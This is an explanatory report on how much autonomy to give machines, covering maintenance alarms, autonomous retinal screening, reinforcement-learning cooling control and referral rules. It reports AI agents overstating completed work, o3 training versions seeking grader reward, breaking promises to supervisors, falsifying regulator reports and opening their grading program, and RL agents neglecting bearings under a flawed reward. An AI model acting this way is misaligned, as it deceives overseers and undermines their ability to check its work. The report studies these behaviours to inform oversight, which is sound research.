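An alarm that catches most failures can still do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) examines software that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot seems about to fail at its task. In one setting, the monitor caught 88% of failures but also flagged about 7% of successful attempts. Given the drawbacks of each intervention, acting on the alarms would have been worthwhile only if the monitor had flagged no more than 1% of successful attempts.

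Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more faults. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on a simulated wind farm with seven turbines, in which a cautious threshold kept false alarms to about 0.08% but missed three of the nine faults. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025), which covers work with the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, also found that the number of false alarms depended strongly on the threshold. Someone therefore has to set the threshold based on what false alarms and missed faults cost the plant.

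### Results in the field

ByteDance ran Falcon for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs. Each false alarm would mean moving work to other machines and running tests unnecessarily, so the company set the threshold for high precision. Falcon raised 50 alarms, and engineers confirmed 40 of them as real faults, which is good evidence that the alarms were worth investigating. How many failures it missed is unknown, because ByteDance keeps the total number confidential. In the earlier test on past data, which used a different threshold, Falcon caught 42% of failures of the same type, with a typical warning of 22 hours.

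"False alarm rate" can mean the share of alarms that are false or the share of machines that are wrongly flagged. At ByteDance, 10 of the 50 alarms were unconfirmed, so 20% of alarms were false, but the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.1% of the more than 10,000 GPUs that month. In the plant with 1,000 machines, the two figures are 73% and 5%. A claim about false alarms is hard to interpret without knowing which figure it refers to and over what period.

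How long a system runs matters because one that checks a machine every hour has many chances to be wrong. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that raised one false alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy machines. Its developers warn that the rate would rise if the system ran for longer. With so few tests, the result is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

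For online software services, *Bian Que* (2026) reports that the share of alerts needing no action fell from 80% to 15% in the six months after a company introduced an AI system. The total number of alerts also fell by three quarters. Part of the improvement came from preventing faults, and part from an agent that holds back alerts it classifies as unimportant. Operators need to check the alerts it holds back, since some may signal real faults.

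Good predictions are of little use if nobody acts on them. The Pentagon told the American armed forces to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found in *Military Readiness* that they had made limited progress until recently and had no firm plans for measuring the results. The forces had started pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The auditors' reasons included weak oversight, a lack of concrete goals and little support from mechanics, according to Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022).

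### From an alert to a shutdown

A maintenance system can alert a person, recommend a repair, schedule the repair or shut the machine down. Each action should have a different threshold because the consequences of a mistake differ.

Each alert takes someone's time, but in the plant with 1,000 machines, a $1,000 inspection is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.6%. The system can therefore raise alerts freely as long as fitters keep responding to them. If it also recommends a repair, it might draft the work order and leave approval to a planner, who may know, for example, that the pump was vibrating because someone was drilling next to it.

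A repair-scheduling system orders the parts and books the fitter itself. A planner can cancel the work until it starts, so correcting a mistake often takes only some rescheduling. Airlines are starting to use AI for this kind of planning, and Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* describes a system that the Irish airline is introducing. ByteDance's first response to an alarm is also easy to reverse. The company moves computing jobs off the suspect machine and tests it, and if engineers find nothing wrong, the machine can go back into service.

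Shutting a machine down usually requires a much higher probability of failure. Suppose that stopping a production line and replacing the part costs $120,000, and a failure still costs $200,000. The threshold is then 60%, so an alarm that is right 27% of the time does not justify stopping the line. If a failure could kill someone, F is far larger and the threshold falls. This is why turbines have long had simple devices that stop them when they spin too fast, without waiting for an operator. The shutdown itself must also be safe. A plant can switch off a pump that has a spare, but shutting down an aircraft's engine in flight creates a new danger.

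Aviation regulators are moving through these levels slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls AI that assists people Level 1 and AI that cooperates with them Level 2. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules for AI, which cover only Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The public could comment until March 2026. In September the agency had not yet responded to the comments, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). It plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

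EASA (2026) has so far issued only a discussion paper on Level 3, which it opened for comment in June. A program that warns an engineer about a worn engine part would fit Level 1. Existing European rules require authorised staff to certify maintenance work before an aircraft returns to service, so a program could not release an aircraft by itself.

### Language models as maintenance engineers

A predictive model does only one part of a maintenance engineer's job. Language-model agents could do more of it, such as finding the right data, choosing a method and writing the work order. Patel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, tested such agents on 141 tasks about cooling equipment in data centres. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The recent readings are all zero because the chiller was switched off, so the agent should answer that it can't make a forecast.

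The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Across 881 recorded attempts by various models, the researchers counted 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. This is a serious fault in an unsupervised system, because a planner who sees a job marked as finished has no reason to check it. Letting agents ask for clarification raised another model's score from 59% to 66%. The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) found that failures were most common when agents had to count things across documents, combine several sources or work out how pieces of equipment were connected.

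Newer models do better on similar work. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents specialised software tools and 99 tasks on engines, bearings, motors and batteries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks with the tools and about 25% without them. Most errors came from using the right tools in the wrong order. The agent's success rate was 84.1% on familiar types of task, but 42.7% when it had to move from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors.

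Li and colleagues compare these scores with the threshold of about 85% that they say industrial studies typically require for unsupervised use. A single threshold is a crude test, because a 15% error rate may be tolerable in ordering spare parts but not in safety checks.

Agents can also build the predictive models. For each of 24 datasets, Chen and colleagues gave agents data from one set of machines and two hours to write a program, then tested the program on different machines. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 43% less error than two simple standard models. It also beat 24 of 30 versions of published methods that it had rebuilt for comparison. Its score fell by a third when it had to write its plan without seeing any data, so much of its advantage came from studying the data. But nearly one attempt in ten produced a program that was worse than the standard models, so a plant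 would have to test each program before relying on it.

Whether a language model should make the final diagnosis is less clear. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven language models on data from 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. They identified the plant's condition correctly 64.7% of the time on their own, and 77.4% when they also received the answer of a small statistical model trained for the task. The statistical model did better alone, at 83.3%.

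The language models' most common mistake was failing to adopt a correct answer from the statistical model. In 140 of the 295 cases where the statistical model was right and the language model was initially wrong, the final answer was still wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never switched to the statistical model's answer when it should have. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always did, but it also abandoned three quarters of its own correct answers when the statistical model was wrong. A plant with a well-tested diagnostic model should therefore keep that model's diagnosis, and use the language model for explanations and paperwork, until the two together prove more accurate on the plant's own machines.

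### Eye screening without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations doctors recommend. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system called IDx-DR to screen for the condition without a clinician reading the retinal images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

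A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough and prompts staff to retake them if they aren't. It then looks for signs such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines them to determine whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, they should be tested again in a year.

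*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on a system that screened 900 people for retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed the patients' eyes had only four hours of training. To establish who had the disease, an independent centre graded more detailed images taken by expert photographers. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustments, including one for the extra high-risk patients in the trial, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, was 90.7%.

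The study's authors included people from IDx, which made the system, but they had agreed the targets with the FDA beforehand and did not grade the comparison images. The result is also more believable because it was worse than the 97% sensitivity a nearly identical system had reached in the laboratory, where the pictures were better and the experts judged the same pictures as the software.

None of the 25 people the system missed had the most advanced retinopathy, but it did miss 3 of the 19 people in whom a detailed scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight. Eye specialists who examined patients directly also missed cases, with average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. Without the software, many patients would realistically get no examination.

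The system could not give an answer for 33 people because their pictures were too poor. Ten of them had the disease, a slightly higher proportion than among the people it could assess. A practice therefore needs to refer anyone without a result to a specialist, because treating "no result" as a negative result would send people with the disease home.

Several such systems now exist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The maker also accepts legal liability for the system's results, which is still unusual. The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes two studies. In one, EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screenings in England. In the other, a randomised trial, autonomous screening raised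 the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye test to 100%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Most of the paper's authors work for the maker of AEYE-DS.

Autonomous reading of medical images is less common outside eye screening. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when the software finds nothing abnormal. In breast screening, a large Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, so a radiologist still read every one.

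### What these tasks have in common

Eye-screening and predictive-maintenance systems are built to detect specific problems. The eye software checks only for diabetic damage. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system did not refer 6 of them. This was not an error, because the system wasn't designed to find glaucoma, but a patient might easily take a clear result to mean that their eyes are healthy. Similarly, a pump monitor trained on bearing failures may not detect a leaking seal. Staff have to know which problems the system doesn't check for, and someone else has to check for them.

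People can also check later whether the system was right, though this sometimes takes effort. A pump that fails without an alarm is hard to overlook, but a patient with missed retinopathy may notice nothing for years, and only the patients whom the system flags go on to see a specialist. A clinic that counts only the specialists' findings will therefore learn about false alarms but almost nothing about missed cases. It could fix this by also sending a small random sample of cleared patients to a specialist. In a plant, false alarms are harder to detect, because replacing a part prevents the failure that would have confirmed the alarm, so the plant needs to examine the parts it removes.

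Finally, both tasks have a safe fallback when the system is unsure or wrong. A fitter can inspect the pump, and a specialist can examine the patient before treatment starts. The annual repeat test gives the software another chance to catch a slowly developing disease. These fallbacks also depend on where the system is used. If the nearest eye specialist has a two-year waiting list, a referral offers much less protection.

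## Agents that learn by trial and reward

A reinforcement learning agent chooses what to do, whereas a pump monitor only predicts failures. The agent learns from rewards instead of known answers. This suits tasks such as running a cooling plant, where engineers can measure the energy used but can't say what the best settings would have been at a given time.

### How the agent learns

At each step, the agent receives the state, which is a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

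r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it arrives one step later and about 35 if it arrives ten steps later.

Many agents learn by estimating the value of each action, which is the total discounted reward they can expect if they take it now and follow their policy afterwards. Suppose an agent earns one point for each hour a pump runs, and estimates the value of running it for another week at 950. The pump runs for 100 hours, and the agent estimates the value of the state it reaches at 900. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the action's value comes to 100 + 0.9 × 900 = 910, so the agent moves its estimate part of the way from 950 to 910. A breakdown lowers the estimated value of the state just before it, then of the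 one before that, until the agent has learned which early decisions tend to end badly.

### When the reward leaves something out

Suppose the agent decides each week whether to run the pump, inspect it or replace the bearing. One bearing wears out each year, and an inspection every four weeks always finds the wear in time. An inspection stops the pump for 3 hours and costs $500. A planned replacement takes 8 hours and costs $3,000, while a breakdown takes 40 hours and costs $30,000.

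| Policy | Hours lost per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Run until the bearing breaks | 40 | $30,000 |
| Inspect every four weeks, and replace if worn | 47 | $9,500 |
| Replace every four weeks | 104 | $39,000 |

If the reward counts only uptime, the agent learns to keep putting off inspections, because this gains seven hours of uptime a year. It also costs the plant an extra $20,500. The learning has worked correctly, but whoever wrote the reward left out the repair bill. If the reward were the negative of the cost, the agent would learn to inspect.

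A low discount factor can have a similar effect even if the reward is right. With γ at 0.9 per week, a $30,000 breakdown a year from now counts as only about $125, less than the cost of an inspection today. With γ at 0.99, it counts as about $17,800.

Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, tested agents that learn when to do maintenance, using records of six real bearings that had run until they failed. At each step, a crew could service one bearing at a cost of 25, and the penalty for a failure was varied from 100 to 10,000. One agent learned to do almost no maintenance and let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000. A second agent did better but still averaged at least one failure per run. A conventional planning program, which searched 20 steps ahead and treated any failure as forbidden, had no failures.

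Lee and colleagues suggest discounting as the likely reason, but it can't be the whole explanation. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 10,000 that is a thousand steps away counts as about 0.4, far less than the 25 for servicing the bearing. But the agent could wait and service the bearing ten steps before it fails, when the penalty would count as about 9,000. Raising γ to 0.999 also made little difference.

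The cost formula favoured neglect. It added 1 for every step that a bearing ran and nothing once the bearing had failed, and it gave no credit for the work a running bearing does. With a penalty of 5,000, the total cost over the whole run was 37,534 if all six bearings were left to fail and 49,176 under the planner's policy of keeping them running, so the agent that abandoned the bearings did better by the measure it was given. Neglect had a higher total cost than the planner's policy only at a penalty of 10,000.

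Rewards for maintenance therefore need to penalise servicing equipment too early as well as too late. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of simulated industrial tasks, includes one about compressors that does this.

### Why autonomy raises the stakes

An agent's actions determine what data it sees next. If a maintenance agent stops inspecting pumps, for example, it also stops collecting data on wear, so its records may show no problem until the first pump breaks down.

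Learning also requires exploration, which means trying actions that may turn out badly. To find out whether a bearing can safely run for 18 months, someone has to run one for that long. Mistakes are harmless in a simulator but expensive in a plant. In a court, exploration would mean giving similar burglars different sentences to see who is arrested again.

Old records are a poor substitute for exploration, because they mostly show the results of the old policy. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had less than a year of records from a cooling plant run by fixed rules. The rules had produced the same settings so often that models trained on these records tended to predict energy use from the other readings alone. The models' predictions fitted the old data well but were of little use for choosing new settings.

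An agent that learns only from records will also overestimate some untried actions by chance, and the records contain no results that would correct those estimates. Since the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google gave its cooling system autonomy in stages. Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from their servers, and the best settings depend on the weather, the workload and the equipment. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first stage. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within limits.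 Human operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

In a test at a working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the energy used by everything except the computers by 15%. The published graph covers one typical day, when engineers switched the recommendations on and then off. This is good evidence that the site had room for improvement, but not that it would save 40% over a year or that other sites would save as much. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers later criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

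The operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the work over more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. So Google let the system control the cooling directly, as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of different combinations of settings, and chooses the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

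The system discards any action if it has low confidence in the result. It checks the remaining choices against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system checks them again before acting. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough that the equipment doesn't change speed suddenly. Operators can switch the AI off at any time and return to the old rules.

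Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Google restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

### Later trials

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, ran a better-controlled test on two commercial cooling plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies this work as reinforcement learning but doubts whether Google's own data-centre system qualifies. However, Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in that system.

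Their agent's state consisted of 50 measurements, and its actions were 12 settings, including which machines to switch on. Its reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used. The agent had to obey 59 limits on its actions and another 24 on conditions such as temperature. At each step, it considered about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded those it predicted would break a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tried one whose effects were less certain. If no action was safe, it returned control to the existing rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

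The agent and the old controller, which Trane had tuned before the test, ran the plants on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent saved 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. These savings are smaller than Google's but easier to attribute to the AI. The agent and the old controller both sometimes broke the limits on temperature and similar conditions, about equally often.

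Writing down the limits was difficult. The plants' managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action.

A more recent system avoids trial and error on the live plant by learning only from past records. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it controlled the fans and water valves of the cooling units in a large commercial data centre. Its reward fell when the fans and valves used more energy or when temperatures rose above a threshold. Its model also included some physics to help it predict conditions missing from the records. In about 2,000 hours of tests, the system cut cooling energy by 14–21% without breaking any safety limits. This is strong evidence that the method can work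 on a real plant, but about 12 weeks of testing is too short to rule out rare failures.

The Japanese company Yokogawa made reinforcement learning a standard function of its plant control system in November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings in data centres are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. An operator considering such a system should therefore test it against the existing controller on its own plant, as Luo and colleagues did.

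### Language models and their graders

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and an automatic grader scores the result, for example by running tests. This can teach the model to do what the user wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. The model behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

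*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the grader's preference or the user's when the two conflict. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both ways work equally well, so any difference between the copies' choices shows whose preference the model follows.

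The invented documents had to describe both what the grader preferred and what users wanted. If they had described only the grader's preference, a model that followed it might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

The versions tended to follow the grader, and did so more as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed much less during training. So the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular.

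The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. In one set of invented documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

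| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could therefore look honest or dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

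The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. For example, a model that had been rewarded for cheating on tests followed the grader much more strongly than the original model. But the evidence on training comes from a single run, and the increase was clear in only two of the four main coding tests. The versions also lacked the safety training released models receive, so the 87% does not estimate how often the public version of o3 would break a promise.

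The result still matters for deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, because a reward-seeking model may behave well in a test and badly where nobody checks. Suppose developers reward a maintenance agent for every work order it marks as complete. If it learns to seek that reward, it may mark jobs as complete without doing them and still score highly. Plant staff need to check a random sample of its reports against the machines.

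### How much autonomy users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can let the agent act without approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used the agent about 750 times did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

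The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed. The agent also helped limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

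Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 80% of the actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test a change before using it and undo it afterwards. Supervising agents in the same way may be less safe in medicine or finance, where it can take an expert to notice that something is wrong.

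### Limits, tests and ways back

Forbidding a dangerous action is usually safer than penalising it in the reward, because an agent can learn to take the action despite the penalty. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the penalty for failures by ten during training, the first agent's behaviour barely changed. They then banned both agents from doing nothing when any working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. This cut the second agent's failures substantially in most settings, but also led to a lot of extra maintenance.

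But the first agent still let four or five of the six bearings fail in most settings. The ban forced it to service a bearing but didn't specify which one, so it could comply and still neglect the one about to fail. A limit has to rule out the harm itself. For the pump, engineers could set a maximum time between inspections and let the agent choose the best moment within it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling system that first learned to imitate existing controls and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on penalties.

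Simulation lets an agent make its early mistakes safely. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its cooling agent in a simulator because learning on the live system could have caused overheating or disrupted services. But a simulator never matches the real system exactly, so success in simulation is not enough to justify autonomy.

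*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for cooling supercomputers, includes a plan for moving to a real one. Engineers first train the agent and build its safety limits in simulation, then test it with real hardware. Next, they run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and records what it would do while the existing controller stays in charge. Finally, they give it control in phases. Shadow mode can reveal strange or forbidden choices, but it can't show what effects the agent's choices would have had. Finding that out requires a limited live trial, such as the one Luo and colleagues ran on alternate days.

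The agent also needs a safe fallback, such as the old cooling rules that Google kept. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) applies a similar idea to scheduling repairs. Its method follows a simple rule whenever it can't identify the best action with enough confidence. A fallback works well in cooling because the system can change a poor setting five minutes later, before it does much harm. But a fallback can't undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, so a person should approve such actions first.

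Finally, an agent should not be able to change the records or tests that determine its reward. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 often searched for the program that graded them and opened it. In a plant, the maintenance agent could be allowed to read the vibration sensors and book a fitter, but not to recalibrate the sensors, raise the alarm limits or sign off its own repairs.

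## Working out when a machine may decide alone

An eye-screening system that cannot read a patient's photographs should refer the patient to a specialist. Referral means that a machine passes a case to a person because the machine is too likely to be wrong. A machine can also be wrong about a clear photograph, so a clinic needs to know how likely an error must be to justify a referral. If the clinic can put a price on both errors and reviews, it can find this threshold with a short calculation.

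### The referral rule

For a given case, let m be the probability that the machine is wrong and h the probability that a person would be wrong. Let K be the cost of an error and r the cost of a person's review. If the machine decides alone, the expected cost is m × K. If a person decides, it is r + h × K. The machine should therefore decide alone when

m × K < r + h × K, or equivalently m < h + r / K.

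Because reviews cost money, the machine can be slightly less accurate than the person and still be the better choice. The largest acceptable gap is r / K, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, so it shrinks as errors become more expensive. The calculation resembles the one for when to replace a part, but this one is used to choose whether the machine or the person should decide.

Suppose a repair shop has to decide whether each of 1,000 used bearings can go back into service. An error costs $10,000, a fitter's inspection costs $50, and fitters get 4% of bearings wrong. The machine may decide alone if its error rate is below 4.5%, which is the fitters' 4% plus $50 / $10,000 (0.5%). Its error rate is 1% on the 800 bearings of a common type and 15% on the 200 of a rare type, so the shop should send the rare ones to a fitter.

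| Policy | Inspections | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides every case | 0 | 38 | $380,000 |
| A fitter decides every case | 1,000 | 40 | $450,000 |
| The machine refers the 200 rare bearings | 200 | 16 | $170,000 |

Referral produces less than half as many errors as either alternative, because the machine is better than the fitters with common bearings but worse with rare ones. The machine's average error rate of 3.8% is below the threshold, so a manager who looked only at the average would let the machine decide everything and pay $210,000 more than necessary.

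Now suppose a supplier changes the grease in the common bearings, which alters their vibration and raises the machine's error rate on them to 6%. Referring only the rare bearings now costs $570,000, more than the $450,000 it costs to have a fitter inspect every bearing. The machine's reported confidence may not change, so the shop will discover the extra errors only if somebody checks the bearings the machine didn't refer.

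### From the reject option to learning to defer

Similar calculations go back to machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow, who worked on them in the 1950s, let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow published the best rule for rejecting cases when the probabilities are known in 1970, and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections.

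Chow's rule gives an error a penalty of 1 and a rejection, where the machine declines to answer, a penalty of c. The machine answers only if its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers only above 80% confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that the penalty for a rejection must be smaller than the penalty for an error. With two possible answers, c must be below 0.5, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

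A fixed c doesn't account for what happens after a case is rejected. If the repair shop counted only the $50 inspection, c would be 0.5% of the cost of an error. The machine would reject even the common bearings, where its error rate is 1%, and the shop would pay $450,000 to have fitters inspect everything. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which c can differ from case to case. Setting c to h + r / K turns it into the referral rule.

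In 2018 David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, in which a model learns both to answer cases and to hand them to a person, taking account of that person's strengths and biases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020. The model refers a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer, which is the referral rule when human review costs nothing.

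To train such a model, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. They add "ask the person" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "ask the person" if the person was right. In use, the model picks the option with the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag devised a training formula whose best solution also minimises the errors of the model and the person together. Developers can't train directly on the number of errors, because most small adjustments to a model leave that number unchanged.

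A model trained this way can learn to decide a hard case itself when the person would find it even harder. For example, if fitters got 20% of the rare bearings wrong, the machine should decide those cases because its own error rate on them is 15%.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks the person's recent record and adjusts its referrals accordingly. It made fewer errors than standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. These tests used simulated experts, some based on real people's accuracy records, so the method still needs a trial with real radiologists.

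Reviewers can also have too much to do. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that shares its work with a few experts. The model can answer each question several times, and the system uses the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. It refers a question if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review plus that of lengthening the queue. In the repair shop, if each extra inspection delayed other work at a cost of $1,200, the threshold for referral would rise from 4.5% to 16.5%, and the machine should decide on the rare bearings itself.

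In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking account of the queue mattered only when the experts had a backlog. The method assumes that experts are always right, which favours referral. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that drops this assumption. It learns during use which of several experts to consult, with a small penalty for each consultation. Its developers tested it on pictures with added noise and three experts who each knew different subjects, and it learned to send pictures to the more suitable experts.

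### What the rule assumes

The referral rule works only for questions whose answers somebody can eventually establish, because otherwise nobody can measure an error rate. A fitter, for example, can cut a bearing open to check whether it was faulty. There is no such test for a burglar's sentence, and no agreement on how serious an error would be, so the rule cannot be used to decide who should choose the sentence. It can still be applied to factual questions in the same case, such as whether an old conviction belongs to this burglar or to someone with the same name.

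Errors also need a common scale. The repair shop's $10,000 covers two different mistakes, returning a bad bearing to service and scrapping a good one. Suppose the first costs $30,000 and the second $500, and fitters make each mistake 4% of the time. If the machine estimates a 3% chance that a bearing is bad, returning it to service has an expected cost of $900 and scrapping it $485. Having a fitter inspect it costs about $105, including the expected cost of the fitter's errors, so the machine should refer the bearing despite the 97% chance that it is good. By the same calculation, the machine can approve a bearing alone if the risk is below about 0.24%, and scrap it alone if the risk is above about 26%.

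The price of an error, K, should include harm to other people. If an error did $10,000 of harm but only $400 of it appeared in the repair shop's accounts, the shop would calculate a threshold of 16.5% and refer nothing. Under Robodebt, much of the harm fell on people who received false debts. If an agency leaves such harm out of K, its calculation will be skewed towards automation.

Finally, the rule needs error rates for each kind of case. Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, but they usually aren't, and the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). To be 95% confident that the machine's error rate on common bearings is below 4.5%, the shop would need to check 66 of them and find no errors. A machine with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only about half the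 time, so the shop should expect to check more.

These rates must also stay the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which presents another method for choosing between experts, states that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases and would need extending if the experts' behaviour changed. The person's error rate must be measured in real reviews, because seeing the machine's answer first may affect how well people check.

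If an expert sees only the cases a system refers, a system that overestimates its reliability on some kind of question will stop referring those questions, and the expert will never correct its errors on them. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by having the system start by treating the model as unreliable at every level of confidence, then refer fewer cases as the experts' answers show that the model can be trusted.

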